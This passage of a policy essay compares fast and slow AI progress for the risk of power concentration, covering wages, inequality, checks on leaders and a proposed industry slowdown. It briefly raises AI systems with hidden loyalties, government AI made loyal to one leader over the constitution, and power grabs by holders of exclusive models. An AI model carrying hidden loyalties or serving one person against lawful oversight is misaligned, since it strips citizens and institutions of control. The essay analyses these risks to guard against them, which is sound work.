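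Forecasters disagree so widely that either column is realistic. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations by 2050, assuming it happens this century. The institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Neither the goal nor the forecast covers robots, and the army may depend on people for longer than the civil service does.

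### Fast and slow progress compared

The pace of progress affects each condition differently.

| Condition | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Value of people's work | Wages may collapse within a few years, before anyone can adapt | Wages may hold up for decades while leverage shrinks |
| Economic inequality | Owners of the leading companies gain sudden fortunes | Differences in saving and returns compound over many years |
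| Checks on leaders | Courts and parliaments have little time to respond, but face the change at roughly today's strength | There are more elections and court cases, and more opportunities to remove the checks |
| Access to frontier models | A lead of a few months may be decisive | Rivals and open models limit what a lead is worth |
| Understanding of events | Change may be too quick for anyone to follow | People can learn, but biased AI has longer to shape their views |
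| Most likely danger | A power grab by people with exclusive access | Gradual concentration, or a head of state who completes a long process of backsliding |

Slow progress has its clearest advantage in the access row. Its effect on checks is the hardest to predict because it depends on who wins elections in the meantime, which no model of AI progress can forecast. Its effect on inequality depends on whether machines can work without people, so a slow period early on, while they still can't, helps more than the same delay later.

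Some people fear a sudden power grab, while others fear that people will slowly lose their leverage. Slowing AI progress reduces the first danger fairly directly. It reduces the second only if people use the extra time to protect their position, because the causes of gradual concentration continue in the meantime.

### What a slowdown would have to be used for

In 2026, several heads of AI companies called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Sam Altman agreed and pledged that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

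Evaluators with good access might discover hidden loyalties or show outsiders how far ahead a company's internal models were. But none of the three steps would by itself strengthen a court, spread ownership of AI companies or decide who a government's AI systems must obey. If a slowdown dealt only with misuse and misaligned AI, AI systems could become safer while fewer people controlled them.

The effect of a slowdown would also depend on what slowed down. Pausing only the release of models would widen insiders' lead. A long pause in training could make job losses more sudden than they would have been under steady progress, if companies kept building data centres at full speed. Restrepo finds that wages adjust smoothly when a shortage of computing power limits automation, because companies automate tasks one after another as they can afford the computing power. When computing power is plentiful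 and automation is limited by what AI can do, each advance can affect a whole profession at once.

If the leading developers agree on how fast to proceed, they may also agree on terms that keep smaller rivals out, and a few executives would be making a decision that affects everyone. Hadshar warns that even an international project with many developers could leave all the important choices to a central committee. A slowdown set by law, with limits that apply to the largest companies and that courts can review, would be safer than a private agreement between those companies.

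Korinek and Suh calculate that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output the longer the slowdown lasted. In their simulations, a fully automated economy grows by 18% a year, while the slowest scenario grows by about 2%. If one country slowed automation and grew at 2% while a rival that started at the same size grew at 18%, the rival's economy would be more than four times as large after ten years. The pressure to abandon the slowdown would be intense, and a country that continued it alone might cede world power to a rival.

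Governments therefore can't count on having twenty years, and should begin with the measures that depend most on the leverage people have now. Laws that require government AI to obey the constitution instead of one leader are easier to pass while officials can still refuse to work with systems that don't. Workers can bargain for shares or for limits on automation while their employers still need them. Courts and legislatures also need their own experts and access to strong models before a crisis begins.

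Better information would also make the extra time more useful. Governments could publish how much of their revenue comes from AI companies, how many officials' jobs AI has taken over, and how far companies' internal models are ahead of the models they sell. They could also test whether essential services would still stop if staff went on strike. These measures would show that people are losing leverage earlier than wages would.

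A slowdown could end when certain conditions are met instead of on a fixed date. After the incidents of September 2026, OpenAI said it would resume training its most capable models only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Legislators could set similar conditions to guard against power concentration, for example by barring armies and ministries from adopting AI that can replace their staff until an independent body has checked whose orders the AI follows. A president who wanted AI loyal to him would have a strong reason to call that body an obstacle to progress, so Congress would need to create the body while Congress could still overrule him.
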